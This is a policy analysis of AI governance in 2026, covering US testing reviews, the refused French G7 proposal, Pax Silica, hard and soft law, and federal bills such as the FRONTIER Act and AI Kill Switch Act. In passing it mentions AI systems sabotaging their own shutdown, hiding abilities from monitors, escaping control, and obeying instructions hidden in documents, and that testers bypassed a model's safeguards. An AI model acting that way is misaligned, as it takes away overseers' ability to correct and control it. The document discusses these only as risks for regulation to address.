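Developers know their models better than any outsider, and the NSA knows things about cyberattacks that it can't publish. A UN body with 193 member states could hardly run a classified hacking test without telling some of them what it contained. This argument is probably the best part of the administration's case on weapons risks.

The knowledge is less concentrated than the argument suggests, though. Britain's testing institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, and Anthropic let it test the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before release. The United States itself belongs to an international network of government testing bodies, according to GMF's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*

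A defender could answer that Britain is a close intelligence ally, and that sharing methods with a network is much less sensitive than sharing results. That is fair, but it only supports keeping the most sensitive tests within a small group of states, not letting companies decline them. Congress could require every developer to undergo testing by the same NSA staff, with the same secrets.

Not all AI firms think their expertise entitles them to decide. At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing and provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks" (KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026)).

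The case for leaving AI testing to a few agencies depends heavily on whether classified tests regularly catch dangers that university researchers and foreign institutes miss when they test without secret information. The US government publishes too little about its tests for outsiders to make the comparison.

### Burdens at home help rivals

Trump has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). His economic adviser Kevin Hassett said in May that nobody in the administration wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs" (Axios, *AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026).

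The American lead is short enough to make delay a serious worry. When the Commerce Department's center tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2, it found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of an American model about four months older. A compulsory 30-day review before release would delay sales, but the developer could keep training its next model in the meantime. The review would use up a quarter of a four-month lead only if all work stopped. The harm from the delay depends on how much a company loses by selling a month later, and on whether banks and hospitals have to wait for a tool they could have used to find their own weaknesses.

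A stronger objection is that rivals have rules too. Since 2023 China has required companies to carry out a security assessment before they offer many generative AI services to the public, and the EU's AI Act binds Chinese developers who sell in Europe as much as American ones. A global rule that slowed everyone equally would leave countries' relative positions unchanged, which is one of its main attractions. Defenders of voluntary national policy reply that a rival might sign an agreement and then cheat, so that only the honest party would slow down.

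The administration's own conduct also suggests that it considers some burdens tolerable. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reports that in early September the administration was pressing other countries to hold off on AI regulation while it debated a new oversight body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Its export controls also kept Fable 5 off the market for about 18 days in June. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Unpredictable domestic restrictions, like predictable ones, can help foreign competitors.

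The best evidence for the claim would be a particular rule causing developers to move research or lose customers to Chinese rivals. Europe may eventually provide such evidence, but the Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models only since August 2026, which is too recent to show an effect on who leads in AI.

### Universal bodies give rivals a say

American officials want to avoid the kind of global body that China has proposed. President Xi Jinping promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at the 2025 APEC summit, and Chinese officials have said that Shanghai could host it. Xi said the body could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community" (Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025)). A government that wants to protect its companies' lead could easily read "public good" as a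 claim on their technology.

No such organisation could bind the United States without its consent, however, and the UN's scientific panel can't bind anybody. Staying away also has a disadvantage. Trump had already flown home when Xi made his proposal, so Xi could present it to the other leaders without Trump there to answer him.

The administration's supporters reasonably reply that weak texts can gain force later, as voluntary standards sometimes do. Foreign governments could write a UN norm into their laws, and American companies would then have to follow it to sell in those countries, even though the US government had never agreed to it.

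But this argument against universal bodies doesn't apply to a group of allies, such as the one the United States refused to join in autumn 2026.

### France's proposal to the G7

The G7 consists of the United States and its allies, and China is not a member. The group had been moving towards joint work on testing for months. In May its digital ministers agreed to further talks on a mutual understanding of risk-assessment frameworks, according to the British government's announcement, *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*. The G7 Research Group records that at Évian in June the leaders unanimously agreed to share data and to have impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing models. At that summit, Trump and his officials also discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global standards with the heads of the leading AI companies (Axios' *Trump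 and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026)).

France, which chaired the G7 in 2026, then proposed a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, sought commitments at ministerial meetings in September and October. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said after the September talks that he had discussed setting up an international safety organisation, according to Karadeglija's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

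Le Hénanff later told the French Senate that the effort had failed. She said the United States wanted to follow its own approach, would not join a statement with the other six countries, and asked them to wait for its assessment. UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which summarises a Politico Europe report, also says that an unnamed White House official called the proposal a vaguely defined framework, said the administration was worried about unnecessary bureaucracy, and pointed to Trump's Super Intelligence Force as the body doing this work. The US assessment may be the Force's report, which is due in February 2027.

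Some early coverage gave a different impression. After the ministers' online meeting on 20 October, Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reported that they had agreed to strengthen cooperation and consider common methods for assessing risks. France published a statement that mentioned incident data and a possible high-level group, but only on behalf of the French presidency. On 9 November France issued a separate *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and planned to return to the G7 talks in December.

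The White House had a reasonable objection if France had not decided what the group would do, and the existing network of testing bodies might already have done part of the work. Because neither objection concerns China, secrecy from hostile states or binding law, the refusal suggests that the administration also wants to keep its freedom of action with friendly countries, at least until it has decided on its own policy.

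### What the United States offers instead

The administration's main alternative is Pax Silica, the security coalition it launched in December 2025 with a handful of partners, including Japan, South Korea and Israel. ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) reports that Helberg said Washington needed something nimbler than the G7 or G20. The coalition has quickly grown to 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* by Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America. Bean defends the coalition but notes that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

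On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Five of the partners are in Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Australia), and the other four are the United Kingdom, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The State Department's text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, commits them to a common understanding of two things they should protect:

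- sensitive technologies essential to AI supply chains, including software, materials and knowledge, if their theft or transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or if their misuse could seriously threaten security;
- critical infrastructure beneath those supply chains, such as ports, energy, communications networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them, if disruption or hostile control would cause significant harm.

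These definitions could cover a Japanese factory's chipmaking chemicals, the port of Singapore and the weights of a frontier model. The signatories call protecting them "a shared endeavor", but the text doesn't require anyone to test models before release or report incidents. It also commits no money, as Key4biz's *Prende vita la “dichiarazione di San Francisco” sulla corsa all’AI* points out. According to a footnote, some participants take "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence.

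Five proposed working groups are to supply Pax Silica's details. They would cover innovation-friendly policy, AI adoption, supply chains, "safe harbors" and supply-chain hubs, and security and resilience. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that officials discussed what the groups could deliver within six months. Vagueness and bureaucracy therefore probably don't fully explain the refusal of the French plan. The clearer differences are that Washington leads Pax Silica and that the coalition mostly protects the technology from outsiders, whereas the G7 group would have examined what the technology does.

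The EU joined Pax Silica in June but was not among the first signatories of the AI supply chain agreement in San Francisco. Helberg expected the European Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Key4biz reports that the EU had reservations about the agreement's vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the possible effects on its freedom to regulate. China objected to closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), although China and the US were discussing ways to warn each other of AI accidents.

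European concern about regulation has some basis in the Declaration on AI Opportunity, an earlier text that 35 signatories endorsed on 25 June at the second Pax Silica summit. They promised to promote innovation-friendly regulation, cooperate on AI and mobilise private companies. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Although its purpose is to have governments regulate less, the declaration is itself an international norm on AI regulation, and the administration objects less to such norms when it writes them.

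Technology exports are also part of the American alternative to global rules. Executive Order 14320 of July 2025 told the Commerce Department to invite industry groups to propose complete packages for foreign buyers, from chips and data centres to models and applications. A country that buys one gets advanced AI without waiting for a treaty, and the United States gains influence over the standards and security practices that come with the equipment. The buyer also becomes dependent on a supplier that has already cut off foreign users once. Partly in response to that cutoff, G7 leaders at Évian discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries or their companies access to advanced American models.

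Work on supply-chain security and exports does not directly address accidents that cross borders. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* notes that the original AI summits aimed to build cooperation on such risks. Helberg has not ruled out this cooperation. In June he called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyber threats and other "real-world harms" (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)). If the working group on security and resilience set up common tests or a way to share incident reports, Pax Silica would be doing much of what France had asked the G7 to do. It would involve more countries, though France, Italy and Canada were not among the first ten signatories.

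## The case that voluntary testing and binding rules support each other

If Pax Silica did set up common tests, the EU could use them to enforce its own law, even though the coalition can't bind anyone. That possibility is an example of the complement argument, which makes four claims:

- Voluntary tests produce the measurements that a legal threshold needs.
- Shared standards let a developer satisfy several authorities with one set of evidence.
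- Security testing covers activities that treaties exempt.
- Technical bodies keep working together when diplomats can't agree.

All four concern complements in the functional sense, measures that work better together.

### Theories of hard and soft law

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that international rules can be hard or soft in three respects. A rule is harder if it legally obliges states to do something, if it is precise about what they must do, and if a third party, such as a court, interprets or enforces it. Shaffer and Pollack adopt this definition in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010) because negotiators can make an agreement more or less binding in practice, whatever its formal status.

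By this measure, the Council of Europe's AI convention is fairly soft. It will bind the states that ratify it, but much of its wording is loose and it has no court of its own. In the EU, the AI Act imposes obligations, and the voluntary Code of Practice adds precision.

A state that signs a binding treaty makes a more credible promise, because breaking it does more damage to the state's reputation or leads to penalties. But states bargain harder over a binding text, and a non-binding one is easier to revise as people learn more. For AI, this suggests putting the duty to test in a law and the instructions for testing in guidance that engineers can update.

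Abbott and Snidal described three ways cooperation can grow. States can add detail to a broad treaty, more states can join an agreement that began with a few, or a non-binding text can lead to a binding one. But they thought soft law was often "preferable on its own terms", so guidance that never becomes law isn't necessarily a failure.

In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2010), Keohane and Victor studied climate policy, where governments had tried and failed to build one comprehensive system. The result was a "regime complex", a loosely connected set of narrower arrangements. They argued that such a set, though not ideal, could work better than any politically possible comprehensive system because it could adapt more easily under uncertainty. In a 2010 lecture of the same title, Keohane said that an optimal comprehensive regime would be better, and advised governments to "make the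 best of a bad situation".

They also set conditions. According to the Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, the arrangements must, among other things, be coherent, accountable and based on sound knowledge, and the climate arrangements fell short. AI may have a similar problem. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) cites research that found no hierarchy and only a weak division of labour among more than a hundred institutions that govern AI. Institutions that do much the same thing don't necessarily complement each other.

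### Tests can supply a legal threshold

Suppose lawmakers want to restrict models that can break into a hospital's network without human help. Testers first build practice networks and have many models attack them. They discard the tasks that all or none of the models solve, check whether the remaining tasks predict success against more realistic targets, and publish their methods and scores. A regulator can then choose the score above which the law applies. Only choosing that score requires legal authority, so a voluntary programme can do all the earlier steps.

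Biden's order and the AI Act both used computing power as a proxy for danger because nobody had an accepted direct measure. The AI Act also lets the European Commission consider benchmark results when deciding whether to designate a model below the computing threshold. If American testers published a reliable test of models' hacking ability, the Commission could use it without a new law.

The OECD's definition of an AI system is the clearest example so far of nonbinding work becoming law. It had no legal force until the EU adopted it in the AI Act, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. But it is easier to adopt than a threshold, because governments can agree on a definition without test data.

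NIST is working on the measurements. One group in its AI consortium writes preliminary standards for testing AI, called "zero drafts". The group makes these drafts as thorough as possible, and NIST will submit them to private-sector standards bodies. Another group, which NIST revived in 2026, shares methods for measuring chemical and biological risks.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that a statute's practical reach often depends on the detailed instruments beneath it, but that only six of the 101 instruments it examined were regulations made under a statute. Better tests could help regulators write the missing regulations. The argument that testing and binding rules support each other has a limit, however, because half of the jurisdictions surveyed have no binding AI instrument of their own. France and Germany can rely on EU law,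 but countries such as Japan and Switzerland have no general AI law for voluntary guidance to complement.

### One set of evidence for several authorities

Governments can use the same measurement without agreeing on a rule. Sweden and France can measure a driver's blood alcohol the same way, although Sweden's legal limit is less than half of France's. Similarly, officials in Washington and Brussels could accept the same hacking test for AI models but disagree about which score is too high.

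The institutes do have to agree on how to run the test. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a hacking task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 20%. An institute that allows ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds will report about 89%, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Someone who saw only the two percentages might think they described different models.

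The United States and the United Kingdom have worked together on AI testing the longest. They agreed to cooperate in April 2024, and that year their institutes jointly evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), found that Sonnet far outperformed other models in biological research but that testers could bypass its safeguards, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. It found that o1 performed about as well overall as OpenAI's older GPT-4o.

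In these joint evaluations, each institute ran its own tests, so they shared access and results more than a single method. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly objected to the lack of standardisation between the two institutes. The companies would benefit from less duplicated work, but they are also right that the institutes have yet to standardise their testing.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes government testing bodies from the EU and nine countries, including the United States. In 2026 the network completed its first guidance on best practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance explains to outside evaluators how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full ability, keep logs, and report settings and scoring so that others can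 compare the results.

The guidance builds on a NIST document, AI 800-2, so American voluntary guidance has already shaped a method that the EU's representatives helped to agree on. If an evaluator follows the guidance and a developer submits the results to the EU's AI Office, it will help the developer meet a legal duty, though nothing yet obliges the AI Office to accept such evidence.

### One model under two sets of rules

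The fictional model Tarn 4, which went through the American cyber review, illustrates how much evidence a developer could reuse. Suppose its developer, Tarn, also plans to sell it in Europe.

Developers often estimate training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the values a model learns) and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Tarn 4 has 400 billion parameters, and Tarn trains it on 20 trillion tokens:

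6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations

This is almost five times the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Tarn must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, which could be before training starts. The Commission would probably know about the model 4 months before the NSA Director designates it a covered frontier model on 25 January 2027.

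| Evidence | Use in the US cyber review | Use under EU rules | Can Tarn reuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of training compute | None, because the threshold depends on hacking ability | Triggers the presumption of systemic risk | No |
| Tarn's own hacking tests, with settings and logs | Give Tarn a reason to ask whether the model is covered | Part of the required evaluation | Yes |
| Score on the classified benchmark | Determines whether the model is covered | None, unless US officials release it | No |
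| Government finding that the model can take over water-pump controllers | Leads Tarn to add a safeguard | Relevant to risks to critical infrastructure | Only if the confidentiality terms allow it |
| Tarn's tests of the new safeguard | Show whether the repair works | Show that Tarn has reduced a risk | Yes, with sensitive details removed |
| Tests for biological and chemical weapons | None | Part of the required evaluation | Not in the cyber review, but perhaps with the Commerce Department's testing center |
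| Tests for loss of control and manipulation | None | Part of the evaluation under the Code of Practice | No |

Tarn can reuse most of the relevant evidence it produces itself, but very little of what the US government finds. The two systems therefore support each other mainly through the company, which decides what to pass on. Unless a law requires disclosure, a developer has little reason to tell one authority about a worrying result from another.

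A model can also meet one threshold and not the other. If the NSA had decided that Tarn 4 was not covered, Tarn could not use that decision alone to avoid its EU duties, because it would not address biological weapons or loss of control. If a smaller model met only the American threshold, the best evidence for the Commission to designate it might be classified.

### Testing what the treaties exempt

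Voluntary agreements give government scientists access to unreleased models. The Council of Europe's convention largely leaves these models out, and the EU's AI Act may not cover them. AISI receives models before deployment under such agreements. In October 2026, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

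Security agencies can also contribute secret knowledge. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, to develop a filter for dangerous conversations about nuclear technology.

These examples show testing filling the gap before release, but not the other large gap, governments' own use of AI for national security. A test might reveal that a commercial model obeys instructions hidden in documents, and an intelligence agency using the model would benefit from the fix. But the test would not determine whether the agency may use the model to monitor protesters. Proponents of the complement argument need domestic law or a treaty without the national security exemption to settle that.

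Voluntary testing also leaves the decision to the developer. Proponents can reply that some scrutiny of unreleased models is better than none, and that states might never have agreed to a convention that covered their security work. Both points are reasonable, but they support testing as a partial remedy until a binding rule covers the same models.

### Technical cooperation and diplomatic quarrels

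The network of testing bodies is the best evidence that technical cooperation can survive political disagreement. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, about two weeks after Trump's re-election, with the United States as its first chair. Three months later the new administration refused to sign the Paris summit declaration, but the United States has stayed in the network.

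In December 2025, the network's members met in San Diego and confirmed its present name, which contains the words "measurement", "evaluation" and "science" but not "safety". The United Kingdom became coordinator. In a press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government said the name reflected the network's evolving priorities. The name may also have made membership easier for a US administration that had removed "safety" from the name of its own testing center, though the press release doesn't mention this.

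The members have kept producing technical work. In Seoul in 2026 they discussed how to evaluate AI agents, and AISI says they will next seek agreement on best practices for testing agents. That same year, the US government rejected global governance in New Delhi and declined to join France's G7 group.

Access to the models themselves was less reliable. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the reason given was "because they're American companies". AISI said in a letter that month that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

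The administration then reversed its decision. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan confirmed this the next day. The Telegraph said Narayan had lobbied for the change but, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

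Politicians interrupted the technical cooperation and then had to restore it, which is almost the reverse of what the complement argument predicts. Narayan was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but said that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

On 13 October the United Kingdom and Canada renewed their partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says their institutes will share information on frontier risks and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They can do much of this without the US government, but would still need American companies' permission to test the most capable unreleased models.

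Cooperation between rivals is less developed. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would discuss ways to share testing methods and warn each other of safety problems. VOA reports that an emergency mechanism the two sides had discussed in September was not yet operational, and that communication still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials. If those officials stopped talking, the two countries would have no established technical channel to use instead.

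### When the parts don't fit together

Secret thresholds are a serious obstacle to reuse. A European regulator can't adopt the NSA's hacking threshold without knowing what it is. The US government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the abilities they cover, the scoring method and a few harmless examples. In a paper for the network, Canada's institute makes a similar recommendation, to be as transparent as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding dangerous data and details of jailbreaks. US officials could also tell the AI Office in confidence whether a model had passed, but the Office would have to trust a result it couldn't check.

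Regulators cannot learn which tests work if the results are not published. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, share the data with the public and set national standards. The US testing center has stopped publishing its AI assessments. It could publish them some months after a model's release, once the developer has had time to fix any flaws.

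Rebecca Finlay, who runs the nonprofit Partnership on AI, wants to go further and link the network's work to the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, which released its first assessment on 1 July 2026. She argues in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) that the link would bring a more global understanding to decisions about what to measure. It would also give countries outside the network a way to influence the tests. But the US government voted against appointing the panel, so a formal link might make the US less willing to stay in the network.

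Incompatible definitions are easier to handle if testers report results for each ability separately. The NSA could then look at the hacking results, and the AI Office could combine them with results on biological weapons and manipulation. But a common reporting format won't give the EU evidence on manipulation if American testers don't examine it.

Shaffer and Pollack argue that states tend to use hard and soft law as complements when they have little conflict with each other, but that powerful states may use one set of rules to undermine another when they disagree about how to share the benefits and burdens.

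Suppose the United States and the EU each have their own hacking test. If they keep both, each side gets a benefit of 1. If they share one test, the side that designed it gets 3, because its companies already know how to use it, and the other side gets 2. Both gain from sharing, but each wants the other to adopt its test, so they may end up with two. Monitoring for cheating wouldn't help, because neither side is cheating.

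Shaffer and Pollack's main example is the transatlantic dispute over genetically modified food. Rules that link voluntary international standards to trade law can make governments bargain over the standards as if they were binding. A binding rule can also become less clear when states promote rival principles elsewhere. Governments could end up bargaining over AI testing standards as if they were binding too, since World Trade Organization rules give relevant international standards legal weight.

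Governments can reduce the conflict by agreeing only on how to run and report a test, and letting each authority set its own limit. The network's guidance takes this approach. It wouldn't have prevented the dispute over British access, however, because Washington and London were arguing about who could see a model first, not how to test it.

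## The case for binding rules, at home and by treaty

Even if every government used the same hacking test, no developer would have to take it or hold back a model that did badly. Supporters of binding rules want to create those duties. Some want Congress to pass a law that requires American developers to submit to testing and lets officials stop a dangerous model. Others want an international agreement that sets common limits for the United States, China and other countries.

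Someone can support binding rules at home without supporting a binding treaty. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, proposes mandatory government reviews so that the country can "win the race the right way", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

### Why cooperation may not be enough

Gottheimer accepts that voluntary cooperation has worked with some companies. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), he credited "good actors" with working quickly with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, its powerful hacking model. But he objected that nobody can count on every developer to do the same.

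Competition gives even a careful developer a reason to hurry, because a company that delays a model for safety can lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a version of this argument in his September essay. He wrote that his plan, apart from the embedded evaluators, needed the whole industry and other governments, including authoritarian ones. He thought even one or two extra years before models became critically capable would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make models behave as intended. A law would slow all American developers together.

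Trump dismissed the idea two days later. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them, and called the claim that AI will take over the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A simpler reason for suspicion is that large companies can afford compliance costs that smaller rivals can't. Whether a bill favors large companies in this way depends on whom it covers and what it requires of them.

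### The federal proposals

| Proposal | Who is covered | Main duties | Who could stop a model | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Developers of foundation models that meet a definition in Commerce Department rules | Give the NSA access before release | The NSA, through recommendations the developer must generally carry out | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Public reports and incident reports; risk plans, audits and outside assessment for bigger companies | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Bars new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
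| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan is rewriting it | Much the same developers | Adds duties on AI systems that help build new models | No change reported | Overrides only weaker state laws |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Operators with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from a system that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Keep the ability to shut the system down; report incidents within 15 days | The Homeland Security Secretary, after an incident | Exempts companies' confidential reports from state open-records laws |
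| Cantwell's framework | Developers of frontier models, including open ones | Meet NIST standards, with continuous testing and audits | Undecided | None reported |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The largest developers | Test models, publish safety plans, report incidents and admit outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Overrides some laws on the same subjects |

Gottheimer introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. It is the only one of these bills that would have a government agency examine every covered model before release. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to check whether a model has serious cyber abilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber abilities.

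A developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. This protects companies from officials who never reply, but a dangerous model could also be released because the NSA was short of staff. Gottheimer rejects leaving the job to outside testing organisations, which he says lack the capacity and the security clearances. The earlier objection to the NSA's double role would carry more weight under his bill, because the agency's advice would no longer be optional.

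The FRONTIER Act relies more on private assessors. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes duties that grow with the company:

- Every developer above the computing threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
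- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also hire a licensed outside organisation, which can see unredacted records at any time.

If the outside organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

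The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if training became more efficient. Tarn 4, a fictional model, can take over water-pump controllers, but it would fall below the threshold because its training used only 4.8 × 10^25 operations.

Tarn 4 might fall outside the AI Kill Switch Act too. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in a well-run training job, so Tarn 4 would need about 33 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, those would cost $67 million, which is below the bill's $100 million threshold. Failed runs and experiments could raise the total above the threshold, but falling chip prices would lower it.

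### How officials could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power looks like a response to the letter that took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June. The Commerce Secretary could first issue a provisional order, which would last up to 45 days and have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would require a written finding, last 90 days, and be renewable only on a new finding.

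With few exceptions, a court could not review the provisional order until the final order was issued. A suspension as short as Fable's 18 days could therefore begin and end without a judge considering it, as it can under existing law. The developer would still gain reasons and a hearing.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who cited some other reason, such as the export of controlled technology, could argue that the procedure isn't required.

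Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could block a model, and no other agency could suspend one, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape, and the damage threshold is much the same as the FRONTIER Act's. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has come near that threshold. The draft would protect developers from arbitrary orders better than the FRONTIER Act does. It would also protect Anthropic from the two kinds of action the government took against it this year. But a judge might take days to act when a released model was already doing harm.

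The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Homeland Security Secretary act without a judge's approval, but only after something had gone wrong. The bill covers unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. It also covers a system that sabotages its own shutdown, hides its abilities from monitors or pursues goals nobody gave it. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime or face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

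The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The revenue condition creates a similar gap. Read literally, it requires a system to have earned $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a new model would not qualify. Officials would have to update the definitions every year and could close this gap by rule, but they could do less about open models that people have already downloaded.

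Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, published a six-point framework in October, but no bill text. NIST would write standards for frontier models, and government and private testers would continuously check models against them. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide suggested that national security experts handle weapons-related tests and outside specialists test for deception or escape. The framework leaves enforcement undecided. It also covers children, workers and consequential decisions about people, which makes it broader than the other proposals in the table.

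Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "superintelligence" and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The pause would cover models trained using more than 10^25 operations, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison, Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

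### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Lieu will hold the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats, and Cantwell may chair the Senate committee that handles much technology law.

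The new majorities can hold votes on bills that the old ones left in committee, but they need Republican support to enact them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if all members vote. Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

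This arithmetic makes Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act risky. A summary she released on 19 November would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without him. Obernolte's office presented the original bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations", and the Republican senator Ted Cruz wants a federal standard for the same reason. Republicans and much of the industry got the uniform standard in exchange for new duties. However, Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stops states from going further, so restoring the uniform standard could lose Democratic votes.

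The full text of the new version was still unpublished on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If a bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Lieu hoped to pass his before then. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

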